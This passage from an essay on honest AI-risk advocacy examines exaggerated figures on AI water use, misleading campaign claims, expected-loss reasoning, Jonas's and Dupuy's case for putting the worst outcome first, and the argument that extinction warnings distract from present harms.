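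Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as paternalistic. Alfred Moore (2018), also replying to John, cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell a patient they had diagnosed with cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that we hear a lot about the public distrusting experts and less about experts distrusting the public. An advocate who decides that people can't cope with a claim hedged with "could" is in much the same position as those doctors.

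John also rules out saying whatever works, proposing that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking". By analogy with wishful thinking, this seems to mean asserting something because you would like people to believe it. A campaigner who keeps a wrong figure in a leaflet because it gets people to act would be doing that. So even someone who accepts John's argument against openness would struggle to use it to defend a false statistic.

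### A bottle of water per email

Claims about AI and water are a good test of the defence because people have traced several of the numbers to their origins.

AI consumes water directly, when water evaporates in cooling a data centre, and indirectly, at the power plants that supply the electricity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated both for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They took a medium-sized request to need about 4 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, or 0.004 kWh. For an average American data centre, the sums are:

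- cooling: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 litres per kWh = 2.2 millilitres (ml)
- power plants: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 litres per kWh = 14.7 ml

The factor of 1.17 accounts for the electricity the building uses for things other than computing. The total is 16.9 ml, so a half-litre bottle covers about 30 requests. Climates and power plants vary, so the researchers gave a range for GPT-3 of roughly 10 to 50 responses per bottle.

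In September 2024 the Washington Post published a much larger figure. Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email* reported that GPT-4 needed 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email, using calculations by Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 estimate. Fortune and many others repeated the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Using GPT-4 to generate 100 words consumes up to 3 bottles* reported that the figure varied by state, from 235 ml in Texas to 1,408 ml in Washington.

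The method hadn't changed, but the assumed electricity had risen from 4 Wh to 140 Wh. Andy Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, a blog post about the statistic, offers a reconstruction of how this happened:

1. Ren had an estimate for a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It implied about 5 Wh for an email.
2. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many.
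3. Multiplying the energy by 26 gives about 133 Wh, close to the 140 Wh in the article.

According to the same reports, though, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion of its parameters at a time, so step 3 alone would make the answer about six times too big. Masley finds other likely mistakes, including the use of measurements from hardware much less efficient than what AI companies use, and concludes that the figure was 50 to 250 times too high. He may have some of the details wrong, since Ren never explained the 140 Wh. But a simpler check also suggests that the figure was too high. The servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so an email using 140 Wh would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, each server handled many requests at once and took a few seconds over each.

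In Bateman and Masley's July 2026 interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, Masley said that Ren had considered the bottle estimate reasonable at the time but no longer agreed with it. Masley said current models use roughly thirty times less water per prompt, which would be about 17 ml. Yet his list of outlets that used the bottle estimate includes Newsweek and Katie Couric Media in February 2026.

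Whether the general impression was right, even though the figure was wrong, depends on which impression we mean. Many readers concluded that their own chatbot use consumed a lot of water, but Masley estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise an average person's water use and emissions by 1%. A defender could reply that the important impression is that data centres strain water supplies, which is true in some places. But people moved by the bottle figure are likely to respond by giving up chatbots, which would do very little to help a town with a data centre and a shrinking reservoir.

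### The data centre in Cerrillos

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* contained a bigger error, and its origin is clearer. One chapter describes residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, resisting Google's proposed data centre. Hao originally wrote that the data centre could use "more than one thousand times" as much water in a year as the town's population of about 88,000.

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley checked the calculation in Hao's endnotes. Google's environmental report gave 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, her figure for Cerrillos in 2019, and got 1,045. But 5,097,946 litres a year among 88,000 people is less than 0.2 litres each per day, about a small glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. Masley guessed that the figure was really in cubic metres (1,000 litres each), which would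 give each resident about 159 litres a day.

Hao answered in the comments. According to her exchange with Masley, the number came from the local water agency's reply to a freedom of information request. She had thought it strange too, and her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres, but the agency didn't answer. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story backed up the number, so she used it.

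Her collaborator investigated again, and on 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction. The agency had written litres instead of cubic metres in its document. Hao took full responsibility, accepted that she should have sense-checked the figure, and printed her new calculation. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

They still disagree about how much water the data centre would have used. The comparison uses 169 litres a second, the most that Google's permit would have let it draw. Masley thinks actual use would have been about a fifth of that, because Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 20% of a similar allowance. Hao replies that scientists don't agree on how far to lower the figure for a data centre that hasn't been built. She adds that companies can seek more water later, as Amazon did when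 it asked for 48% more at its data centres in Aragon, Spain.

| Version | Data centre, litres a year | Residents, litres a year | Data centre ÷ residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's original text | 5.33 billion | 5.1 million | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.045 |
| Using a fifth of the permit, as Masley assumes | 1.07 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.2 |

Masley's claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 therefore combines a thousandfold error, which both now acknowledge, with an assumption that she rejects. His post also wrongly converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year. The correct figure is about 1.39 billion, though this hardly affects his conclusion.

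Hao also corrected a sentence saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that figure for *withdrawal*, which includes water that is later returned to its source. Their projection for consumption, mostly evaporation, was about a tenth as large (0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, against 4.2 to 6.6 billion). Most of the difference is water that power plants take in and return. Hao changed "consume" to "use", and Masley praised her for fixing both of the main problems.

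### What remains true about local water

A data centre that might use as much water as all the households in a town is still serious. Molly Taft makes this point about Cerrillos in WIRED, noting that Chile has had nearly fifteen years of drought. Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that AI's water use isn't a nationwide crisis in the United States, but that new data centres will be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

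Ren's more recent work explains why yearly totals can hide this. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, projects that American data centres will account for roughly 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, if they use water as intensively as in 2024. That share is fairly modest, but many data centres need most of their water on the hottest days. On their busiest day they often use 6 or more times as much as on an average day, and sometimes over 10 times as much. Public systems must be able to supply that busiest day. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

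This also means the two sides of the argument over Cerrillos contradict each other less than they seem to. If a data centre uses five times as much water on its busiest day as on an average day, its yearly use is only 20% of what it would be if every day were its busiest. Masley's discount could therefore be about right for comparing yearly use, even though engineers would have to plan for the full 169 litres a second. Researchers have mostly neglected peak needs. Only one of the studies assessed in *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a review of the field, had quantified them.

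### Two campaigns against AI companies

In February 2024 campaigners held a protest against OpenAI with the message "Stop working with the Pentagon!" OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, which covers what customers may do with its public services, but the policy still forbade using them to develop weapons. The organisers' first announcement wrongly said that the company had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission. They corrected this but didn't mention that the announced work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans.

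Three or four pro-Palestinian activists reportedly came because they thought OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI. A critic says he had warned the organiser that people without the context might think so. She replied that it hadn't occurred to her that readers would assume the work involved weapons, and that the people who checked her text knew the subject too well to notice. She objected to how easily OpenAI had dropped a restriction without announcing it, and questioned what would stop it from allowing weapons next.

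That is a reasonable worry, and she could have explained it while saying what the Pentagon work was. If OpenAI later took on weapons work, that would support her argument, but people would still have been mistaken at the time about what they were protesting. The correction fixed the name of a document but not this more important misunderstanding.

The other case is a press release from Stop AI, a group that planned to blockade OpenAI's office in October 2024. It said that polls of AI experts put the chance of AGI wiping out humanity at 14–30%. That range combined the averages of two separate surveys. The 14% came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, and the 30% from a smaller one whose respondents, according to one of Stop AI's own organisers, were largely self-selected. He published his objections alongside the release, including that the two numbers didn't belong in one range.

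His note doesn't make clear whether the 14% was a mean or a median, and the two can differ widely. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Even if both numbers were medians, a reader would naturally take "14–30%" to mean that experts' estimates fall in that range, when individual answers could be well outside it.

Stop AI would argue that the figure was, if anything, too low. The release put the chance of extinction above 99%. The colleague who wrote it also thought that surveys understate the danger, because researchers don't want to believe that their profession could end the world. The organiser answered that researchers might equally overstate it, because they have worked for decades in a field that keeps promising powerful AI soon. If the 99% figure were right, a reader whose estimate rose from 1% to 20% because of the release would be closer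 to the truth. But a reader can't use a misdescribed survey to judge whether the 99% is right, and the survey was supposed to be the independent evidence.

### What the false claim costs

People combine what they hear with other things they know, so a false claim can lead them astray even if they reason well. As one reader of Masley's post pointed out about Cerrillos, if the local supply could really provide a thousand times what residents use, the data centre could free enough water for the entire town by cutting its own use by 0.1%. So the exaggerated number, taken seriously, makes the threat to households look smaller than the correct one does.

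The listener at the start of this section has a similar problem. Her belief about catastrophe is more accurate than before, but she now also believes, wrongly, that experts agree, so she may dismiss a well-informed sceptic as a crank. An advocate who looks only at her belief about catastrophe will miss this harm.

People also find errors, and some then doubt everything else the speaker has said. One commenter had wanted to read Hao's book for its account of OpenAI firing its chief executive, Sam Altman, but decided not to buy it after her first reply. Another called her absurdly credulous about any claim that made AI look bad. The first commenter later explained that the mistake bothered him less than her failure to admit it when the evidence was plain, which suggests that a prompt correction would have done less harm to her credibility. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has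 Nothing to Do With Water* separates the issues more carefully, accepting that the AI industry has done "some reproachable things" but denying that wasting water is one of them.

Companies benefit too. WIRED quotes an opinion piece by the heads of an industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, that describes data centres' water use as "minimal" and smaller than that of America's golf courses. This doesn't address the case of Newton County, but people will probably find it easier to believe if they have just learned that a widely quoted figure was a thousand times too high.

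A defender could reply that most people never check. When readers warned Stop AI that its 99% figure would make it look like a crank, someone objected that activist groups often succeed while disagreeing with experts. That may be true, and the bottle figure did spread widely. But the people who do check probably include journalists, officials and opponents, who can affect what happens next.

Officials also need specific numbers. A water authority must decide how many gallons a day to provide, by when, and who pays. Han and colleagues describe a Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons a day of spare capacity, where a request for 1.2 million led to improvements costing the developer more than $100 million. Fortune (2026) reported that in New Mexico, Oracle announced a switch from water-intensive gas turbines to fuel cells after a report that a planned data centre would need close to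 a million gallons a day. Neither "a bottle per email" nor "a thousand times the town" would help with these decisions. Someone who believed the bottle figure might ask for a limit on water per prompt, which could leave demand on the hottest days unchanged.

### Stating a simplification

Advocates can still use rough figures. The teacher who uses the planetary model of the atom can tell her pupils that it is a rough picture, so that they know not to rely on the details. An advocate can likewise say what a figure covers, when it dates from and which way it is likely to be wrong.

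Google's water figure for its Gemini chatbot shows that stating a number's limits doesn't help much if you then ignore them when making a comparison. Google estimated that the median text prompt uses 0.26 ml of water, about five drops. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, points out that this excludes water used to generate electricity. Masley estimates in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that including it would give about 1.6 ml. He doesn't think the omission was deceptive, because Google had defined its measure clearly. But Google also compared its on-site figure with Ren's estimates, which included power plants, and Masley agrees with Ren that this was misleading.

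The Washington Post presented its figure as an estimate. Verma and Tan wrote that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify", and they named the model, GPT-4, and the kind of data centre. Others dropped those details and applied the number to chatbots in general, long after GPT-4 had stopped being typical. Anyone who still uses the figure knowing that Ren has given it up is leaving an error uncorrected, even if it was an honest estimate in 2024.

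Hao could have stated her doubt before she made the error. She knew that the number looked strange and that the agency hadn't answered, but her readers didn't. If she had added a sentence saying so to the endnote, any of them could have done Masley's division. Writing that sentence might also have led her to leave the comparison out.

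## The case for giving the worst outcome most attention

Even an advocate who has checked every figure and stated every doubt may have only a page or a few minutes, and must choose what to cover. Many choose the worst outcome because the most is at stake there, even if they think it probably won't happen.

### Ranking dangers by expected loss

People often compare dangers by their *expected loss*, which is the probability of each danger multiplied by the size of the loss it would bring. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100, and a 90% chance of causing harm to jobs with a loss of 2. The units don't matter as long as they are the same for both.

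- catastrophe: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- job harm: 0.90 × 2 = 1.8

On this view, advocates should give the most attention to catastrophe, even though it is unlikely and harm to jobs is almost certain. People reason in much the same way when they insure a house against fire.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, however, its score falls to 1 and job harm comes first. The order changes at 1.8%, so an advocate who puts catastrophe first needs to show only that the chance is above that, not that it is 5%. A listener who thinks the chance is 0.1% makes no arithmetic mistake when she worries more about jobs.

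People can also dispute the estimated losses. If the catastrophe would be ten times worse than assumed, it ranks first at any probability above 0.18%. If job harm would be three times worse, its score rises to 5.4, which is higher than the score for a catastrophe with a 5% chance.

Someone who can't decide whether 5% or 1% is nearer the truth doesn't have to pick one. If she finds them equally credible, she can use the average, 3%, and catastrophe still comes first. Job harm would overtake it only if she were more than 80% confident in the lower figure. Disagreement among experts is therefore a weak reason for an undecided person to ignore the danger.

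It is a bigger problem for a campaign, which also has to persuade people who have already made up their minds. If the only argument for a law is a 5% chance of catastrophe, an opponent who convinces the public that the chance is 1% may defeat it. Campaigners can guard against this by asking for measures that would be worth taking even at 1%, or by giving other reasons for the same law.

### What one more voice adds

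Expected loss measures how bad a danger is, but the good an advocate can do by talking about it also depends on how neglected it is. Suppose 1,000 people are already campaigning about catastrophe and 10 about jobs, and the value of one more campaigner is the danger's score divided by the number already at work. One more campaigner is then worth 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 on catastrophe and 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18 on jobs, which is 36 times as much even though the danger to jobs is smaller.

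The value of repeating a warning may not fall this neatly. The first person to give it can look like a crank, and the tenth may make it respectable. When Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, millions of people had already seen the warning, but he probably made it harder to dismiss.

Advocates also have different expertise. Hubinger can describe what his team at Anthropic has and hasn't worked out about controlling a superintelligence. A labour economist can't, and if she spends her one television interview on extinction, viewers won't hear what she knows about jobs. So even if all advocates agreed that extinction was the gravest danger, they wouldn't all have to lead with it. All this also assumes that talking about one danger doesn't reduce concern about others, which is an empirical question.

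### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for putting the worst outcome first without relying on a calculation. He made the case in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas worried more about the slow effects of rising production, consumption and population than about nuclear war, which he thought ordinary fear could mostly prevent. For technology this powerful, he proposed giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

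He had several reasons. One was that technology's effects now reach further than anyone can predict, so we can't simply wait to find out which prophecy is correct.

Jonas also argued that one of the two possible mistakes would be far worse than the other. If we act on a false prophecy of doom, we miss an improvement but can perhaps try again later, whereas acting on a false prophecy of bliss may leave nobody to try. Sève (1990), in *Hans Jonas et l'éthique de la responsabilité*, explains that this is why Jonas doesn't accept the reply that a good outcome is more likely. Good odds don't entitle us to risk an irreversible loss. Jonas also doesn't trust future inventions to repair the damage, because they may solve only part of the problem or create new ones, and we can't expect them to rescue us every time.

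His third reason was moral. Almost anything we do puts some of other people's interests at risk, but Jonas thought nobody was entitled to risk all of them. He held that the existence or essence of humanity must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". He allowed an exception for supreme danger, which might justify some wars, but not for technology that only improves already comfortable lives. Supporters of AI would reply that the exception should cover a cancer patient, whose life is not comfortable. Jonas would probably have disagreed, because a disease that kills some people does not threaten humanity as a whole.

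A *heuristic* is a method of finding something out, and Jonas called his approach the "heuristics of fear" because he thought fear could teach us what we value. We often notice how much something matters only when we imagine losing it. He cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a book that can teach us in this way. A reader who recoils from its drugged and contented citizens discovers that she wants more from life than contentment.

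Jonas thought we had a duty to imagine what might happen to future generations, and a second duty to let the thought move us, since we won't share their fate and don't naturally fear it. He did not mean that we should panic. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) stresses that he wanted this fear only to give people an adequate emotional motive for acting responsibly.

Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 1% changes the ranking by expected loss, but it doesn't change Jonas's view, because for him it is enough that the worst is possible. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) contrasts this view with the precautionary principle in law, which lets governments act before the science is certain but takes economic costs into account and expects governments to adjust their measures as knowledge improves. As Sève notes, Jonas compared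 his approach to that of Descartes, who rejected as false anything he could doubt. Jonas likewise treats whatever might dehumanize us as if it certainly would.

If a disaster only has to be possible, Jonas's rule can't guide us, because terrible things are possible whatever we do. An AI system might kill everyone, but it might also help to design a vaccine against a virus that would otherwise kill everyone. The rule would then forbid both building the system and refusing to build it. To choose between them, we have to ask which disaster is more likely, so an advocate drawn to the rule because they are tired of defending a percentage would still need probabilities.

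Sève makes the related criticism that Jonas's ethics mostly forbids things and gives little help in deciding where to stop. Jonas was wary of tampering with human nature, but most people think it is legitimate to prevent parents from passing on a serious hereditary disease. Sève doesn't think Jonas's principle is especially helpful in deciding where to set the limit after that, though he does find it useful to think ahead about threats.

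### Dupuy's Noah

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, thinks that people fail to act on warnings mainly because they don't believe what they know. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he dresses in sackcloth and ashes, as if in mourning. When a crowd asks who has died and when, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

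Dupuy takes from this story the method of treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and looking back at the present from a time after it has happened. A warning usually describes what will happen if nobody listens. When a radio station warns of heavy traffic, for example, drivers understand that the road may stay clear if enough of them avoid it. Dupuy thinks a catastrophe has to seem more real than that before people take it seriously. He also sees a problem with his method, because people who are completely convinced that the flood is coming have no reason to build an ark to prevent it.

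In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy also argues against using personal probabilities for catastrophes at all. An ecosystem may absorb damage for years, then suddenly collapse when it crosses a threshold. While the threshold is far away, weighing costs against benefits reveals nothing to worry about, and once it is close, he thinks we must avoid crossing it no matter what. He adds that nobody can predict events that depend on future knowledge, because predicting the knowledge would mean already having it. This seems to apply to AI, since what systems can do in ten years depends partly on ideas nobody has had yet.

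But people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Someone who would give up benefits worth 2 to rule out a loss of 100, but wouldn't give up benefits worth 10, acts as if the chance of the loss were between 2% and 10%. Dupuy himself begins by citing the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Dupuy's argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but we still need to compare one danger with another.

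### Deciding and telling

Even if the worst outcome should decide what we do, that doesn't justify telling people only about that outcome. Suppose a ferry captain thinks there is a 5% chance of a storm that would sink her ship. She may be right to stay in harbour, but that doesn't entitle her to tell the passengers that a storm is coming. She can tell them that the crossing would probably be fine but that she isn't willing to risk it.

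If she raises the chance she reports from 5% to 10% because sinking would be so terrible, she also distorts the passengers' reasoning. Those who already take the severity into account will now count it twice. With a loss of 100, they will calculate an expected loss of 10 instead of 5. The same thing happens to officials whose advisers each exaggerate the likelihood of a danger a little for safety's sake, and the officials can no longer tell a remote possibility from a probable disaster.

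Jonas said little about how to address the public, and some of what he said is alarming. He left the "public communication of the sobering truth" to the art of politics. He thought politicians might eventually need to get people to accept a more frugal life through a "noble lie", Plato's name for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. He also considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might become necessary. But he hoped that "the grim truth can also inspire", and called this the better hope.

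Dinneen reads Jonas's passages on lying and tyranny as warnings about what a crisis might force on us, meant to make us change our habits while we still have a choice. This interpretation is generous, but it fits the rest of the book. Dinneen also points out that Jonas's method offers only a grim *possible* future, and that leaving communication to politicians invites them to blur the difference between a worst case and the truth. Sève thinks Jonas's principle permits and even requires people to present the darkest forecasts, to alert those who aren't paying attention.

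Jonas does give one argument that supports stressing danger in public. At the end of his book, he admits to being one-sided and appeals to Aristotle, who advised people to lean away from whichever fault they are more prone to. By that reasoning, an advocate should lean towards alarm if the public is complacent. This can justify choosing what to emphasize, but not claiming certainty where there is none. The argument also depends on what the audience already believes. A speaker who thinks the public is too frightened can use the same advice to justify dwelling on the benefits, and a post as widely read as Coxon's will reach some readers who are complacent and others who are already terrified.

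Keeping quiet about the odds also raises a democratic objection. Bertrand notes that Jonas's approach could make democratic procedures harder to put in place. Many voters don't accept the rule that the worst possibility should decide everything, and an advocate who tells them only about that possibility in effect applies the rule for them without asking.

Dupuy's method needn't involve this kind of concealment. An advocate could ask an audience to imagine that it is 2040, that people have lost control of AI, and that a journalist wants to know what they could have done in 2026. The listeners can then look back from the disaster, as Noah's did, without anyone telling them it will happen.

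### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected loss has a well-known weakness, which philosophers illustrate with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises to pay you a huge sum tomorrow if you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give him of keeping his word, he can name a sum large enough to make handing over your wallet look like a good bet.

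Warnings of extinction can work in the same way if the loss includes everyone who might ever have lived. If the loss rises from 100 to 10 million, a danger with a one-in-a-million chance scores 10, twice the score of the 5% catastrophe in the original example. With losses this large, almost any imaginable disaster will outrank existing problems.

An argument based on Hubinger's estimate doesn't depend on this kind of reasoning. At a 10% chance, a catastrophe has the same expected loss as the job harm in the example if its loss is 18, nine times the loss from job harm. Most people would think the death of everyone now alive is more than nine times as bad as widespread unemployment. So an advocate who accepts something like 10% can leave the distant future out of the sum, unlike one who believes the chance is one in a million.

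A simple remedy is to ignore any danger below some very small probability, but that cut-off should apply to the combined risk rather than to each risk separately. If 1,000 projects each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, we might dismiss every one of them and still face a total risk of about 1%.

Very small estimates also deserve less trust, because the chance of a mistake in an argument for "one in a million" is usually much greater than one in a million. The true figure could be higher or lower, and at that scale the proposed remedy might be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Such a figure is therefore a very weak basis for a campaign.

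This objection is stronger against Jonas than against someone who uses probabilities, because he has no obvious way to treat a one-in-ten danger differently from a one-in-a-billion danger. He wanted people to base their imagined futures on the best available science, which would rule out pure fantasy but not the many extremely unlikely disasters that scientists can describe.

### The nuclear comparison

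Avoiding one danger can mean giving up something that would have saved lives. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this point in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* by comparing warnings about AI to the fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies worked for years to create this fear, and that exaggerated safety concerns then held back the building of nuclear plants. As a result, according to Ng, pollution from other energy sources caused millions of early deaths and carbon dioxide emissions rose enormously.

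Ng offers no evidence in the letter for what the oil companies did or for the number of deaths, and both claims need it. But a town that rejects a nuclear plant still needs electricity, and if it gets that electricity from coal, the smoke may kill people whose deaths nobody connects with the decision.

The comparison with nuclear power fits AI in one important way. People who hear only about nuclear accidents tend to compare a reactor with no reactor, when they should compare it with whatever would replace it. Similarly, people who hear only about AI's dangers may not think of patients who would live longer if AI sped up medical research.

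Nuclear power is also a hard case for Jonas. Sève mentions nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years, as an example of the new kind of harm Jonas had in mind. Yet Jonas also feared gradual ecological disaster, and giving up nuclear power for coal could make that worse. His rule is to listen to the prophet of doom, but here one prophet would warn against using nuclear power and another against replacing it with coal.

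In other ways, nuclear power and AI are quite different. Even a very bad reactor accident leaves people alive who can shut down similar reactors and learn from the mistake, whereas nobody could learn from extinction. Engineers can also use decades of operating records to check whether a particular fear about reactors is exaggerated. No such record exists for superintelligence, so it is hard to prove the danger and also hard for Ng to show that the fear is "overblown".

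The alternatives to nuclear power and to AI also differ. If a country builds a coal plant instead of a nuclear one, the coal plant does new damage. If a government delays a powerful AI system, people may mostly go on using older systems or doing the work themselves. The delay can still lead to many deaths if the new system would have helped to cure a disease, but the harm depends on what the government delays and for how long.

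Ng also chose a case in which, as he tells it, people were too afraid. A critic could answer with asbestos or leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades after people had warned about them. Such examples show that too much fear and too little can both kill, but not which mistake we are making about AI.

Ng says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He aims his charge mainly at organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI, and at companies that stress the danger to block open-source competitors. His comparison with the oil companies is partly about these motives, and it gives no reason to think that Hubinger's 10% is wrong.

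### When leaving out a benefit changes the advice

Ng is right that missing out on AI's benefits is a loss, but that doesn't mean every warning has to list them. Whether leaving them out matters depends on what the advocate is asking people to do.

Suppose a proposed policy would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the policy is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now suppose it would also delay some of AI's benefits. If the loss from the delay is 0.5, the policy still has a net benefit of 0.5, but if that loss is 1.5, the policy does net harm of 0.5.

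A listener who hears only about the danger, and assumes that the policy has no downside, will support it. Despite her incomplete picture, she reaches the right conclusion if knowing about the benefits would not have changed her mind, and the wrong one if it would have. So leaving out a benefit misleads people about what to do when the omitted fact would change the advice. The Federal Trade Commission uses a similar test, asking whether missing information would affect what a consumer does.

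The answer also depends on how likely the listener thinks a catastrophe is. The policy in the example removes a fifth of the risk. If it would do the same whatever the starting risk, the results are:

| Chance of catastrophe before the policy | Value of the policy | Worth it if delay costs 0.5? | Worth it if delay costs 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | no | no |
| 5% | 1 | yes | no |
| 10% | 2 | yes | yes |

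An advocate who puts the chance at 10% may honestly think the benefits don't matter here, because she would support the policy with either delay. But a listener who puts it at 1% should oppose the policy with either delay, if she knows how long it would hold up the benefits. The advocate usually doesn't know what probability each listener has in mind. So she should ask whether the missing fact would change the view of a reasonable person who is less worried than she is, not just whether it would change her own.

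Both sides need to avoid overcounting losses. If a policy delays a cure by five years, patients the cure would have saved in those years die, but later patients still get it, so a critic shouldn't count the cure's entire value as lost. If an advocate's loss of 100 already includes the future benefits that extinction would destroy, the advocate shouldn't add those benefits again.

The benefits of AI can also affect which policy is best. Suppose that stopping all AI research and stopping only the training of the most powerful models would each cut the risk from 5% to 4%. The first would delay benefits worth 1.5, and the second would delay benefits worth 0.5. A listener who knows nothing about the benefits has no reason to prefer the second policy, although only the second is worth adopting.

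The same test applies to people who give reassuring facts. In *Fear Mongering & Fact Mongering* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), the philosopher Adam Briggle discusses a newspaper article by the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. that announced "good news" about climate and natural disasters. Briggle finds no factual error in Pielke's argument. But he points out that the report Pielke took his findings from also stated, in bold type, that the warming of the climate was "unequivocal", and that Pielke left this out.

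Pielke wanted a carbon tax, and Briggle thinks good news might have made him more persuasive to people who distrust alarm. But when Pielke gave a similar message to a US House committee in 2017 and ended by mentioning a modest carbon tax, the committee laughed it off. He had given its members many reasons not to worry, which left them with too little reason to want the tax.

Advocates can't apply this test if they don't recommend anything. Coxon's readers had to choose their own remedies, and the benefits they needed to know about depended on their choice. An advocate who asks for a limit on training the most powerful models can find out which benefits that limit would delay and tell people, perhaps in only a sentence or two.

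## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other harms

Ranking dangers by expected loss is a reason to lead with extinction only if talking about one danger doesn't draw too much attention away from the others. Many critics think it does. They say that while politicians and reporters argue about whether AI will kill everybody, they neglect the people already harmed by AI-enabled fraud, mistaken AI judgments or job losses to AI.

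### The distraction argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a careful early version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in the summer of 2023. Leading AI researchers had by then signed a one-sentence statement calling it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Richards and colleagues thought most of the signatories were sincere but hadn't considered the side effects of speaking out.

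Their argument assumes that attention and money are limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders can't support everything. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, it must take attention and money from other work, including work on jobs, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision-making systems.

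They also describe how a rule aimed at one danger could make another harder to deal with. A law against releasing AI models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it might also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies dominate it. This problem goes beyond competition for attention, because the law could do that damage even if people paid full attention to every danger.

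Richards and colleagues claim that putting extinction first may hold back work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". The second claim is hard to reconcile with limited resources, since an hour spent on biased lending software can't also be spent on superintelligence. They could reply that protecting people from manipulation by today's AI also helps protect them from future AI. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would need quite different safeguards won't accept this reply.

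The argument returned in September 2026, when the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) said that warnings like those of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger "distract from the real, present-day harms" of the industry, such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. The column also offered three guesses about why Anthropic mentioned existential risk in its share prospectus, one of which was to draw investors' attention away from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Ball (2026) made the same complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

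### What would have to be true

Crowding out is a good reason not to warn people about extinction only if attention is limited, extinction and present harms compete for the same attention, and the attention taken from present harms matters more than what the warning achieves. Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, but the other two conditions can easily fail.

Whether warnings of extinction seem to crowd out present harms can depend on whether we measure shares of AI coverage or count stories. Suppose a news site publishes 100 stories a week, including four about AI, all on present harms. After a warning about extinction, it drops six stories on other subjects and publishes ten about AI, five on extinction and five on present harms. Present harms fall from all of the site's AI coverage to half of it, but they gain a story, so only the measure of shares shows crowding out. If the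 ten stories were instead seven on extinction and three on present harms, present harms would lose a story, and both measures would show crowding out.

Whether that one lost story matters more than the seven new ones depends on how likely extinction is. The Los Angeles Times columnist thinks AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind", which would make the seven stories close to worthless. A reader who accepts Hubinger's 10% could call those seven the most important stories of the week and the bottle of water per email the distraction.

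In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as it usually appears in the press, where it is mostly about companies and politicians. In this version, talk of extinction has four effects, which together draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

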